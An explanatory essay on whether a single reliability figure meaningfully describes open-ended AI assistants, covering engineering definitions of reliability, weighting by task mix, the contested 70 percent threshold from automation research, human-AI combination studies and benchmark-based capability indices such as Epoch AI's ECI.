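# Whether a single reliability figure is meaningful for open-ended AI assistants

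## What a reliability figure measures

A reliability figure is one number for how often a system gets things right, such as "90 percent accurate". Engineers calculate such figures for car starters, aircraft radios and the protection systems of nuclear plants, and psychologists who study automation use them to describe alarms and decision aids. Developers, testers and journalists now use them for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These assistants run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to reply to whatever a person types. They are open-ended because nobody fixes in advance which tasks they will get or how people will phrase them. The same assistant may shorten a letter one minute and work out a total from a bank statement the next, and it may be much better at the first task than the second. Researchers disagree on whether one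 number can usefully describe such a system, and much of the disagreement is about what the number would have to mean.

### The engineering definition

In engineering, reliability is the probability that an item performs its intended function without failure for a given period under given conditions. In *Reliability*, a short NASA tutorial, Adams divides this definition into four parts (a probability, a function, a time and a set of conditions) and considers a reliability statement complete only if it contains all four. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard vocabulary uses nearly the same wording, and its online entry, Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), says the conditions include mode of operation, stress, environment and maintenance. SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)*, from a reference work for systems engineers, adds that somebody has to define the function explicitly.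 The US standards institute, NIST, also uses an international standard's version of the definition in its framework for managing AI risks.

As an example of a proper reliability statement, Adams says that an aircraft navigation set has a reliability of 0.9991 for operating as its requirements document specifies over the next 10 hours in flight. Without the 10 hours, the figure could refer to a minute or a year. Adams still thinks the statement is slightly incomplete, because 0.9991 is an estimate and the reader should also get an interval around it.

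He also gives an example in which a buyer who knew only the mean life of two manufacturers' products could not tell which was more reliable. Both products have a mean life of 100 hours. The first has the same risk of failure in every hour of its life (an exponential distribution), while the lifetimes of the second cluster around the mean (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40 hours). On a 10-hour mission, the first has a reliability of 0.905 and the second 0.988, so the first is nearly eight times as likely to fail.

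Engineers can measure a radio's reliability over hours of use. For a device that acts only when called on, such as a car starter or a reactor's protection system, they count demands instead and estimate the probability of failure on demand. An assistant also acts only when called on. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a stated number of future tasks without failure, under a stated pattern of use. For one task, this is the ordinary success rate. For $n$ independent tasks (each in a fresh chat, say), it is the success rate to the power $n$. An assistant that gets 90 percent of tasks right thus has about a 35 percent chance of getting ten in a row right. Either number is a correct figure for the assistant's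 reliability, so the figure is ambiguous unless the number of tasks is given.

The conditions matter more for software than for hardware. A program doesn't wear out as a bearing does, and a deterministic program with a fault will fail on the same input every time. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the traditional reason for still describing failure with a probability: nobody knows exactly which inputs trigger the faults or which inputs will turn up. One person may hit a fault every week while another, running the same program on different inputs, never does.

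Zhao cites a 1984 study by E. N. Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. A program with many faults can therefore be reliable if its users seldom do the things that trigger them.

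Software engineers call the pattern of demands an operational profile. For an assistant, a plainer name is the task mix, which is the share of each task class among the tasks the assistant receives from a given user, organisation or test. A task class is a group of tasks that the assessor treats as alike when stating a success rate.

The function is the part of the definition that fits assistants worst. A navigation set comes with a requirements document, but a language model has no specification, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out, so people judge failure informally, by factual errors or by departures from what a human expert would have answered. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues sorted replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant ones. Models trained to follow instructions were right more often, but they also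 dodged fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked plausible. Whether they became more reliable depends on whether a dodged question counts as a failure, and on how much worse a plausible error is than "I don't know".

### How the figures reach the public

Most reliability figures for assistants are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is the share of tasks the model gets right. Developers publish these scores in model cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that the cards for Claude 3 and GPT-4o gave each score as a single number.

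A hallucination rate covers a narrower kind of failure. It is the share of answers in which the assistant made something up. In an audit of answers, an outside organization, such as a broadcaster or a research group, puts a list of questions to the assistant and has people check the replies. These figures can't be converted into one another. An assistant that declined every hard question could have an excellent hallucination rate and a poor benchmark score. But each figure is a count of successes or failures over a collection of tasks, and every collection has a task mix, whether or not anyone chose it with users in mind.

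Well-known failures are a different kind of evidence, because they can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many answers were right. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, mention the Air Canada chatbot that gave wrong information about bereavement fares, and a report by Deloitte Australia for the government that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation. They use such incidents only to classify the causes of failure.

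They also don't accept an average benchmark score as a statement of reliability, because it measures capability. They say a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the intended users, inputs and tools) and evidence from the exact system in use. Zhao makes nearly the same distinction. Many benchmarks consist of hard tasks chosen to expose weaknesses, so they are useful for comparing and improving models but may not represent anyone's ordinary work. A score can therefore overstate or understate how reliable an assistant is for a particular user. Someone who mostly wants emails tidied up may well see a higher success rate than the benchmark score.

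### The figure as a weighted average

If the task classes do not overlap and together cover everything a user asks, the overall success rate is

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of task class $k$ in the task mix (the shares add up to one) and $r_k$ is the success rate in that class. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine their results in this way, first from narrow classes to broad ones and then from broad ones to the whole model. The shares can come from a log of past use or from a declared profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which applies the method to teams of AI systems, adds a rule for drawing up the classes: tasks within one class should be interchangeable as far as difficulty goes.

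To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose an assistant succeeds on 98 percent of requests to rewrite a text, 86 percent of factual questions and 54 percent of calculations from documents. One user mostly asks it for rewrites, and another mostly asks for calculations.

| Task class | Success rate | First user's task mix | Second user's task mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting text | 98% | 60% | 10% |
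| Factual questions | 86% | 30% | 30% |
| Calculations from documents | 54% | 10% | 60% |
| **Overall success rate** | | **90%** | **68%** |

For the first user, $R = 0.6 \times 98 + 0.3 \times 86 + 0.1 \times 54 = 90$ percent. For the second, $R = 0.1 \times 98 + 0.3 \times 86 + 0.6 \times 54 = 68$ percent. The assistant is the same for both users, so the difference comes entirely from their work. The second user's figure is just below roughly 70 percent, the level under which, according to research on automation, an aid can leave people worse off than no aid.

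Shifting ten percentage points of the mix from rewriting to calculation lowers overall success by 4.4 points, and across all possible mixes the figure can range from 54 to 98 percent. The mix can also change how two products rank. A rival that got 85 percent right in every class would look worse than this assistant to the first user and much better to the second.

The average also describes one person's work poorly. In a hundred tasks, the first user meets about ten errors, and between four and five of them are in the ten calculations. The average success rate is about 90 percent, but no class of task has that rate. The assistant gets 54 percent of this user's calculations right, however well it does at rewriting.

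Averages of measured scores also depend on the task mix. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues ran GPT-4o, now an old model, on two tests of reading comprehension. It got 90.9 percent on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2 percent on RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. Its average is about 87 percent with nine tenths of the weight on BoolQ, and about 59 percent with nine tenths on RACE-H. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 and 84 percent, so the same change in weights moves its average only from about 89 to 85. The more a model's scores differ between types of task, the more the mix affects its average. These weights are illustrative and don't come from usage records. GPT-4o's RACE-H score is a little suspect, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini got 82 percent on the same questions. Something in the test set-up may have lowered the larger model's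 score, but that would not change how the weighting works.

### What else goes into the average

The success rate of a class is an average too. Write $x$ for one particular request in its exact wording, $q_k(x)$ for how often that request occurs within class $k$, and $s(x)$ for the chance that the assistant handles it correctly. Then

$$r_k = \sum_x q_k(x)\, s(x)$$

and several things that a user might care about disappear into the sum.

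A reliability figure depends partly on how users word their requests. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" are the same task to a person, but they are different inputs to a language model and may get results of different quality. Zhao therefore uses two distributions, one for how often each task occurs and another for how often users word it in each way. Both vary with the users. A test that contains one wording per task measures reliability only for that wording.

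A reliability figure also averages over repeated runs. An assistant normally picks its words partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next, and $s(x)$ need not be 0 or 1. The 86 percent on factual questions could mean that the assistant always answers 86 questions in a hundred correctly and always gets the other 14 wrong, or that it answers every question correctly in 86 percent of runs. Asking again would often reveal an error in the second case, but would only repeat the same wrong answer in the first.

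Users differ in their phrasing and standards as well as their mix of tasks, so one person may accept a reply that another considers a failure. The assistant also changes. Zhao treats the assessed system as including the model's weights, the developer's standing instructions, the sources from which it retrieves text, its filters and the routing of requests between models. A change in any of these can make an earlier figure out of date, and the user may have no sign that it happened.

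The figure is also subject to ordinary sampling error. If an assistant gets 90 of 100 test tasks right, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 84 to 96 percent. More tests narrow the interval but, as Zhao stresses, do not correct a wrong task mix.

A user would most like to know $s(x)$, the chance of a right result on the current request. This is the local reliability, and $R$ is its average over all the tasks that the test or the user included.

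### Three views

Zhao and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues hold that a single figure is meaningful as long as it is reported with the users, tasks and version it covers and the definition of failure it uses. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives priority to local reliability, because success can differ sharply between similar-looking tasks (he calls this jaggedness) and users normally cannot see where it drops. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, study AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and hold that a mean success rate cannot substitute for any of these.

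All three can accept the formula, but they disagree about how much of the variation inside it a user can safely ignore. That disagreement is partly about facts. One question is how much the success rate changes with different wording, a second run or a different user. If it changes by a point or two, a figure reported with its conditions loses little information; if it changes by tens of points, even the rate for a single task class is unreliable. Another question is whether anyone can draw up task classes that users recognise and testers can keep up to date. A third is whether people who are given a figure check more where the assistant is weak, or see "90 percent" and trust it equally on everything.

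## The 70 percent threshold in research on automation

Psychologists who study automation have tried to work out how reliable an aid must be before people are better off with it than without it. The usual answer, about 70 percent, comes from a literature review by Wickens and Dixon (2007), *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*. Diagnostic automation reads data and infers what is going on. Examples include a cockpit warning about nearby aircraft and software that marks suspicious bags on an X-ray screen. Its output is usually a yes or a no, so it can err by reporting something that isn't there (a false alarm) or by failing to report something that is (a miss). If the threshold also applied to AI assistants, a single reliability figure would be useful because anyone could compare it with the threshold.

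### How Wickens and Dixon found the threshold

The review's abstract gives 20 studies and 35 data points, each comparing performance with an imperfect aid to performance on the same task without one. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), count only 16 studies that met the review's conditions. A study had to include an unaided baseline and let users see all the raw data available to the aid. It also had to give enough detail for Wickens and Dixon to calculate the aid's reliability, meaning the share of all events that the aid judged correctly. Finally, users had to know, from training or at least from their instructions, that the aid made mistakes.

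Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. They gave 2 or −2 to a few comparisons from studies that had tested several levels of reliability, where people did significantly better or worse at one level than at another that itself differed from the baseline.

Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores, with reliability as the predictor. The line slopes upward and crosses zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. Below this crossover point, people with an imperfect aid do worse than people without it. They also found that reliability affected performance more when workload was high.

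### Why people do worse with a poor aid

It is a little strange that a poor aid does any harm, because the raw data were in view in every study and an operator could in principle have ignored the aid and done as well as before. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, call one version of this rule "best decides", in which operators ignore the aid if they are more accurate than it is and always follow it if they are less accurate.

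They express accuracy as sensitivity, written $d'$, which measures how well an observer tells real cases from empty ones. A $d'$ of 0 is guessing and a $d'$ of 5 is nearly perfect. Under "best decides", the sensitivity of the person and aid together is simply the higher of their two values. An ideal operator could do better still by weighing the aid's evidence against their own. If the two make their errors independently, and the aid reports how strong its evidence is, the best attainable sensitivity is

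$$d'_{\text{ideal}} = \sqrt{(d'_{\text{person}})^2 + (d'_{\text{aid}})^2}$$

This can never be lower than the person's own sensitivity, however bad the aid is.

Suppose half of the cases are real, a person working alone judges 75 percent of all cases correctly, and the aid judges 60 percent correctly. The ideal operator would get slightly over 76 percent right with this aid, and someone who ignored it would stay at 75. A person who flipped a coin whenever they disagreed with the aid would get 67.5 percent, and one who always followed it would get 60. All four have the same aid, so any loss comes from how they use it. The crossover point is therefore a finding about human behaviour and doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

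Wickens and Dixon attribute the behaviour to workload: people depend on an imperfect aid because it saves attention for their other tasks. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, add that people may keep depending on an aid that has become so unreliable that they would do better to ignore it.

Some of this dependence may be sensible. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) had participants look for threats with an automated aid while keeping a drifting cursor on target. They accepted some loss of accuracy in finding threats so that they could give more attention to this tracking task. A person using an aid below the crossover point may thus do worse at the aided task but better overall. The data Rein and colleagues collected fit this account, since all nine of their negative results come from tasks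 that were not the operator's main one.

People also adjust, at least partly, to the quality of an aid. Schuler combined earlier experiments in a meta-analysis and found that when a larger share of alarms were correct, people more often followed them without checking. They responded to the absence of an alarm in the same way, and they checked the raw data more often as the aid got worse.

When people have only one task, the usual mistake can be relying too little on an accurate aid. Bartlett and McCarley asked participants whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, and gave them an aid that was right 93 percent of the time. The participants did far worse than an ideal operator would have. Bartlett and McCarley also compared seven models of joint decision-making, and the two least efficient came closest to the participants' actual performance.

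Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler found a similar result in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. They had 60 students search blurred grids of numbers for the digit 3, with a red or green cue beforehand indicating whether it was there. In two of the four groups, one colour was right 75 percent of the time and the other 90 percent, so the cues were right in about 81 percent of all trials. Anyone who always followed these cues would have had a sensitivity of 1.93. The students reached 1.64 in their first block of trials with cues and 1.46 in their second, by which time they reached 1.41 without cues. An aid that was right well over 70 percent of the time therefore gave practised users no significant benefit, because they gave its advice too little weight.

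### How firm the number is

Rein and colleagues repeated the calculation because the FAA wanted to know whether its Conflict Probe tool was accurate enough to show to controllers at their radar screens. The tool predicts up to 20 minutes ahead when two aircraft will come too close. They kept Wickens and Dixon's four conditions but applied them more strictly. They dropped seven of the 16 studies, mostly because these had no comparable baseline or compared the baseline only with an average over several levels of reliability. They then added three other studies, which gave them 34 comparisons from 12 studies.

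They also replaced the five-point scores with effect sizes. An effect size (here Cohen's $d$) is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. This is a better measure than a score for significance, which depends heavily on how many people took part. The fitted line was

$$d = 7.11 \times \text{reliability} - 4.64$$

which reaches zero at 0.65. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.72. Its lower end is worse than guessing on an evenly split yes-or-no question, so the data barely limit the threshold from below. When Rein and colleagues removed two extreme results from a single study, the estimate moved to 0.62.

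Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at "around" 0.75 in the introduction to an experiment, citing Wickens and Dixon and an earlier experiment rather than making a new calculation. The figure is inside the interval that Wickens and Dixon gave and just above the one that Rein and colleagues found later. The 0.70 and 0.65 estimates differ because they draw on different studies and score them differently, while 0.75 seems to be a loose statement of the older estimate. None of these differences is large compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

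A bigger problem is that only two of the 12 studies showed people doing worse with an aid, and the same research group ran both, using very similar flight simulations. In the other ten, every comparison showed either no difference or a benefit from the aid. Rein and colleagues point out that without those two studies there would be no crossover point to estimate.

Reliability also explains only 24 percent of the variation in the studies' effect sizes. One aid with 67 percent reliability improved performance by about three standard deviations in an artificial visual search, while another with the same reliability improved certified air traffic controllers' performance by only 0.07 standard deviations. At 80 percent, operators of simulated drones did slightly worse with the aid than without it. These studies support the claim that better aids help more, but they give little reason to believe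 that an aid at 72 percent is useful and one at 68 percent is harmful.

### Two rates behind one figure

Even for a simple alarm, the percentage of correct judgments leaves out something that users need. If an alarm sounds, the user wants to know how likely it is to be true. This is the alarm's positive predictive value. The negative predictive value is the chance that the device is right when it stays silent. Wiczorek and colleagues note that both follow from Bayes' theorem, and that both depend on the base rate, which is the share of cases in which there really is something to detect. If $h$ is the hit rate (the share of real cases that set off the alarm), $f$ is the false alarm rate (the share of empty cases that do) and $p$ is the base rate, then

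$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}$$

A detector with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent is right in 90 percent of cases at any base rate, but its predictive values change with the base rate.

| Base rate | All judgments correct | Alarms correct | Silences correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 8% | 99.9% |

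At the lowest base rate, 10 of every 1,000 cases are real, and the detector catches 9 of them. It also gives false alarms in 99 of the other 990 cases, so only 9 of its 108 alarms are correct. A broken detector that never gave an alarm would be right in 99 percent of cases.

One experiment in the FAA analysis used an aid with 95 percent reliability that detected only 40 percent of the signals, and only 40 percent of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that about 4 percent of events were signals, so an aid that never raised an alarm would have been about 96 percent reliable. The aid still improved people's performance.

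The percentage correct also depends on which cases without an event the assessor counts. FAA engineers tested Conflict Probe on recorded traffic from the Washington control centre, shifting the flight times to create conflicts. They counted about 17,000 pairs of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. Rein and colleagues used these counts to calculate a reliability of 96 percent for the best version of the tool. But many of those pairs were so far apart that no controller would have worried about them. If the cases where the tool correctly gave no alarm are left out, the best figure is 19 percent. The same tool can therefore be well above or well below the 70 percent threshold, depending on the counting method, even though only about 20 percent of its alarms are correct.

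The studies behind the threshold have this problem too. Some counted no correct silences, while in others they made up as much as 95 percent of events. The estimates of 0.70 and 0.65 therefore average reliability figures that don't all measure the same thing. The studies in effect had different task mixes, often as an unintended result of the experiment's design.

Two aids with the same reliability can also affect people differently. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) compared two aids that warned drone pilots of faults, each 60 percent reliable. One aid's errors were mostly missed faults, and its users took their eyes off the ground they were supposed to be surveying. The other's errors were mostly false alarms, and its users were slower to turn to the instruments when an alarm sounded.

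Wickens and Colcombe used aids that made 20 errors in 80 cases, making them 75 percent reliable. The errors were ten misses and ten false alarms in the first experiment, and four misses and 16 false alarms in the second. Student pilots complied less readily with the second kind of aid, but they detected conflicts more accurately and did better at a simultaneous flying task. Misses seem to have hurt their performance more than false alarms did.

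But predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, isn't a better single number. Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable relation between it and how much the aid helped people. In one visual search experiment, the aid improved performance by between one and two standard deviations even though only 23 percent of its alarms were correct. Perhaps a false alarm in such a search takes only a quick look to dismiss. The same error rate would be much more disruptive if each alarm meant evacuating a building.

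### Constant and varying reliability

Using a threshold assumes that an aid has one reliability, which people can get used to. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested what happens when the reliability changes. In two experiments, forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand, managed the fuel, and watched for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems that an automated monitoring routine had failed to detect.

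Parasuraman and colleagues used "reliability" to mean the percentage of malfunctions that the routine detected. This hit rate differs from the percentage correct that Wickens and Dixon used. Reliability stayed low or high throughout for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people monitoring one with varying reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this effect complacency. It probably occurs because busy people have no new reason to check a routine that keeps behaving the same way, whereas occasional runs of failures give them one. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability was constant.

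Classical research on automation did study unstable reliability, but its evidence that variation can keep people alert may not carry over to AI assistants. The varying routine in the experiment changed only over time, and its users experienced both levels of reliability within the first 20 minutes. An assistant's success varies from one request to the next, so a user who mostly asks for easy things may go for weeks without a visible failure. For that person, the assistant behaves like the constant routine until they ask for something harder. The participants could also see on their instruments that the routine had missed something, whereas an assistant's user gets no such signal when a well-written paragraph contains a wrong date.

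### What carries over to assistants

Assistants do some diagnostic work, such as checking whether a contract contains a mistake or an email is a fraud, and the points above about base rates and alarms apply to that work. But most requests ask the assistant to produce something.

What 70 percent accuracy means depends on the task. When yes and no are equally common answers, guessing is right half the time, so 70 percent is only two fifths of the way from guessing to perfection. Guessing would almost never produce a working program or the correct total of a bank statement. An assistant that does either 60 percent of the time is doing something difficult, and it may be very useful to someone who can quickly tell good results from bad ones.

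However, checking an assistant's output is often harder than checking an alarm was in the experiments. An operator who doubted an alarm could look at the data the aid had used. Someone who asks for a summary of a long report they haven't read can check it only by reading the report, which is the work they wanted to avoid. All the studies behind the threshold required the raw data to be in view, so they excluded this situation.

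The threshold also compares aided people with a known level of unaided performance, and this level probably matters more than any fixed percentage. Let $h$ now stand for the share of tasks of some kind that a person gets right alone, and $r$ for the share that the aid gets right. If the person follows the aid on a randomly chosen fraction $a$ of the tasks, their success rate is

$$a r + (1-a)h$$

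which is higher than $h$ only if $r$ is higher than $h$. In this simple model, the crossover point is the person's own success rate. A novice at 55 percent gains from an aid that is right 60 percent of the time, while an expert at 95 percent loses by using one that is right 90 percent of the time. Rein and colleagues had the same worry about experienced controllers, who might do worse with an aid of even 80 or 90 percent reliability because they are already so good.

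A much larger body of evidence supports part of this model. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with the AI than without it, which is the comparison that the 70 percent threshold concerns. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured positive results of this kind.

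They also made a stricter comparison, between the combination and whichever of the two was better alone. The combination was worse by 0.23 standard deviations on average. This means that leaving the task entirely to the better of the two would have given a better result, not that the AI harmed its users.

The result depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better, and beat the person by 0.46 when the person was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study in which the AI was 73 percent accurate on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews got 55 percent right alone and 69 percent with the AI, while people classifying pictures of birds got 81 percent right alone and 90 percent with the AI.

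The hotel reviews fit the simple model, since 69 percent lies between 55 and 73. The bird results don't fit it. People who were already better than the AI improved further with its help, so they can't have followed it at random. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Their data don't test this directly, but it would explain both results and how an aid can be less accurate than its user and still help. The contrast with the drone operators may be due to workload, which Vaccaro and colleagues did not examine.

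*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the experiments may have given people too little chance to learn when to trust an AI. This reply re-analyses the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and looks at whether participants had practice trials and feedback on their answers. Practice and feedback should matter most when people and AI are good at different cases. An assistant's users often get feedback late or not at all, and the feedback they do get covers a wide range of tasks, so fifty good summaries may teach them little about whether to trust the next calculation.

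The meta-analysis contains little evidence about the ordinary work of assistants. About 85 percent of its effect sizes come from tasks with a fixed set of options, and in more than 95 percent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only 34 effect sizes come from tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image. On these tasks, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.48. This gain isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, but it differs significantly from the loss of 0.27 on decision tasks. The experiments also predate today's assistants by more than three years, and they exclude any task that either a person or an AI could not do alone.

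That last omission matters because many people use an assistant for things they could not do on their own, such as writing a program or reading a letter in a foreign language. Their unaided success rate is close to zero, so almost any assistant is an improvement if a wrong result is no worse than no result, but often it is worse. For example, a traveller who trusts a wrong translation of a timetable can miss a train they would have caught by asking somebody at the station.

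The 70 percent figure therefore doesn't transfer to open-ended assistants. It was an uncertain estimate even for the alarms and warnings it came from, and the evidence of harm below it comes from a narrow set of experiments. The user with an average of 68 percent in the earlier example is not worse off just because the figure is below 70. Whether the assistant helps them depends on how well they would do each task alone, how easily they can check the result and how serious a mistake would be, which the assistant's overall success rate doesn't measure.

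The explanation for the threshold applies to AI assistants better than the threshold itself does. People with too much to do depend on an aid even where it performs worse than they do, and a busy office worker with an assistant is in much the same position as an operator watching several displays. To avoid worse results from relying on the assistant, the worker would need to know which tasks they do better than it does. They can't learn this from an overall reliability figure unless the assistant is about equally good at everything they ask of it.

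## The case for a single figure

A company that answers a million requests a day needs to know how many will go wrong, and an overall success rate helps it estimate that. The same rate gives an office worker little help in deciding whether to check one particular calculation, but defenders of the single figure mostly have uses like the company's in mind. Some also make the bolder claim that an AI system's results on very different tasks depend so heavily on one underlying quantity that one number can stand in for many.

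### Counting failures across a population

If an assistant handles $N$ requests and its success rate over those requests is $R$, the expected number of failures is

$$N(1-R)$$

An assistant that is 90 percent reliable will fail at about 100,000 of a million requests. The expected total is the same however unevenly the failures are spread across tasks, because expected values add. An assistant that failed at a tenth of the requests in every task class would leave as many bad results to correct as one that failed at every request in a single class, and nothing else, if that class made up a tenth of all requests.

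An insurer also needs to know how much the failures cost. Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. The invented assistant from earlier succeeded on 98 percent of rewrites, 86 percent of factual questions and 54 percent of calculations. Suppose a failure costs 1 dollar for a rewrite, 5 dollars for a factual question and 50 dollars for a calculation. The user who mostly wants rewrites then loses about 2.50 dollars per request, and the user who mostly wants calculations loses about 14 dollars. The second user has roughly three times as many failures but between five and six times the loss. An insurer could use each user's loss as a single figure to set a premium, but nobody could calculate it from the overall success rate alone.

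Self-driving cars already have rates of this kind. Companies that test them in California report disengagements (exits from autonomous mode), and Pan and colleagues analysed 479 that Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox recorded between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies rank differently by total count than by events per mile, so a regulator needs the rate. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance expected of independent events. After Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish an apparent fall in Waymo's rate from no change. An assistant's failures probably cluster too, since one faulty update can reach every user at once. Clustering doesn't change the expected total, but a bad day can have many more failures than one would expect from the average.

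These calculations all need a success rate for the tasks people actually bring. Software engineers estimate one using an operational profile, their term for the task mix. The profile lists all the system's operations with the probability of each. StickyMinds' *More reliable software faster and cheaper* defines an operation as a major task that returns control to the system when complete, such as processing a fax call. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described how to draw up a profile and use it to plan a system's development and testing.

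For example, Musa (1999) gives part of the profile of a telephone system called Fone Follower. Answered voice calls without a pager make up 18 percent of its operations, unanswered ones 17 percent and fax calls 15 percent. A tester who follows this profile would devote about 180 of every 1,000 test cases to answered voice calls without a pager. The share of tests that pass then estimates the success rate users will see. If the testers run out of time, they will at least have tested the most common operations the most.

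An assistant has no such list of operations, but its provider has a record of what people ask. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published studies that sort samples of conversations by the kind of help people wanted. The average could combine tested success rates for each class of task, weighted by the shares in such a study. The result would describe the provider's users as a whole, so an insurer that covers an accountancy firm would need the firm's own mix of tasks. Somebody would also still have to show that the published categories make good task classes.

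### Benchmark scores that rise and fall together

A weighted average needs new weights for every user. This matters less if models that are better at one thing are usually better at everything else, which is roughly true of AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. (A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

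Squaring 0.73 gives 0.53, so a model's rank on one benchmark typically accounts for about half of the variance in its rank on another. A weighted sum of benchmark scores can capture more, and principal component analysis finds the sum that captures the most variance between models. If all 17 benchmarks had a correlation of exactly 0.73 with one another, that sum would capture about 75 percent of the variance in ranks. The real correlations differ from pair to pair, so this is only a rough guide. Epoch AI reports in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that a single dimension approximates its data from 39 benchmarks well. It named the main pattern in the remaining variance "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

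Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from mixing old and new models. As Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks with sparse results over a long period have higher correlations. Two benchmarks may both rank every 2026 model above every 2023 model but rank the 2026 models in opposite orders. Someone choosing between current products would therefore learn less from the common factor than the correlations suggest.

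Researchers have also disagreed about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites a 2023 analysis that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another from that year that found only one. It treats the conflict as a sign that the analyses did not meet certain preconditions, such as using tests that cover most of the relevant abilities. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applies factor analysis to more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and warns that aggregate scores contain substantial measurement noise. A small difference in rank may therefore be due to noise alone.

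The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, turns the common dimension into a scale. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, which is its ECI. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from a collection of benchmark results. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and gives every other model a 90 percent credible interval relative to those two models. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 isn't 15 percent more capable than one at 130.

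According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index can compare models that nobody has tested on the same benchmarks because it places models and benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the same approach to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations. The index is strongest for these uses and less useful for measuring how often a model gets things right. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty score (145.4), although WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles.

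| ECI of the model | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model with an index value of 150 should therefore score 13 points higher on the puzzles than on the machine-learning problems, while one at 140 should score 14 points lower. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark so readers can convert an index value back into an expected score.

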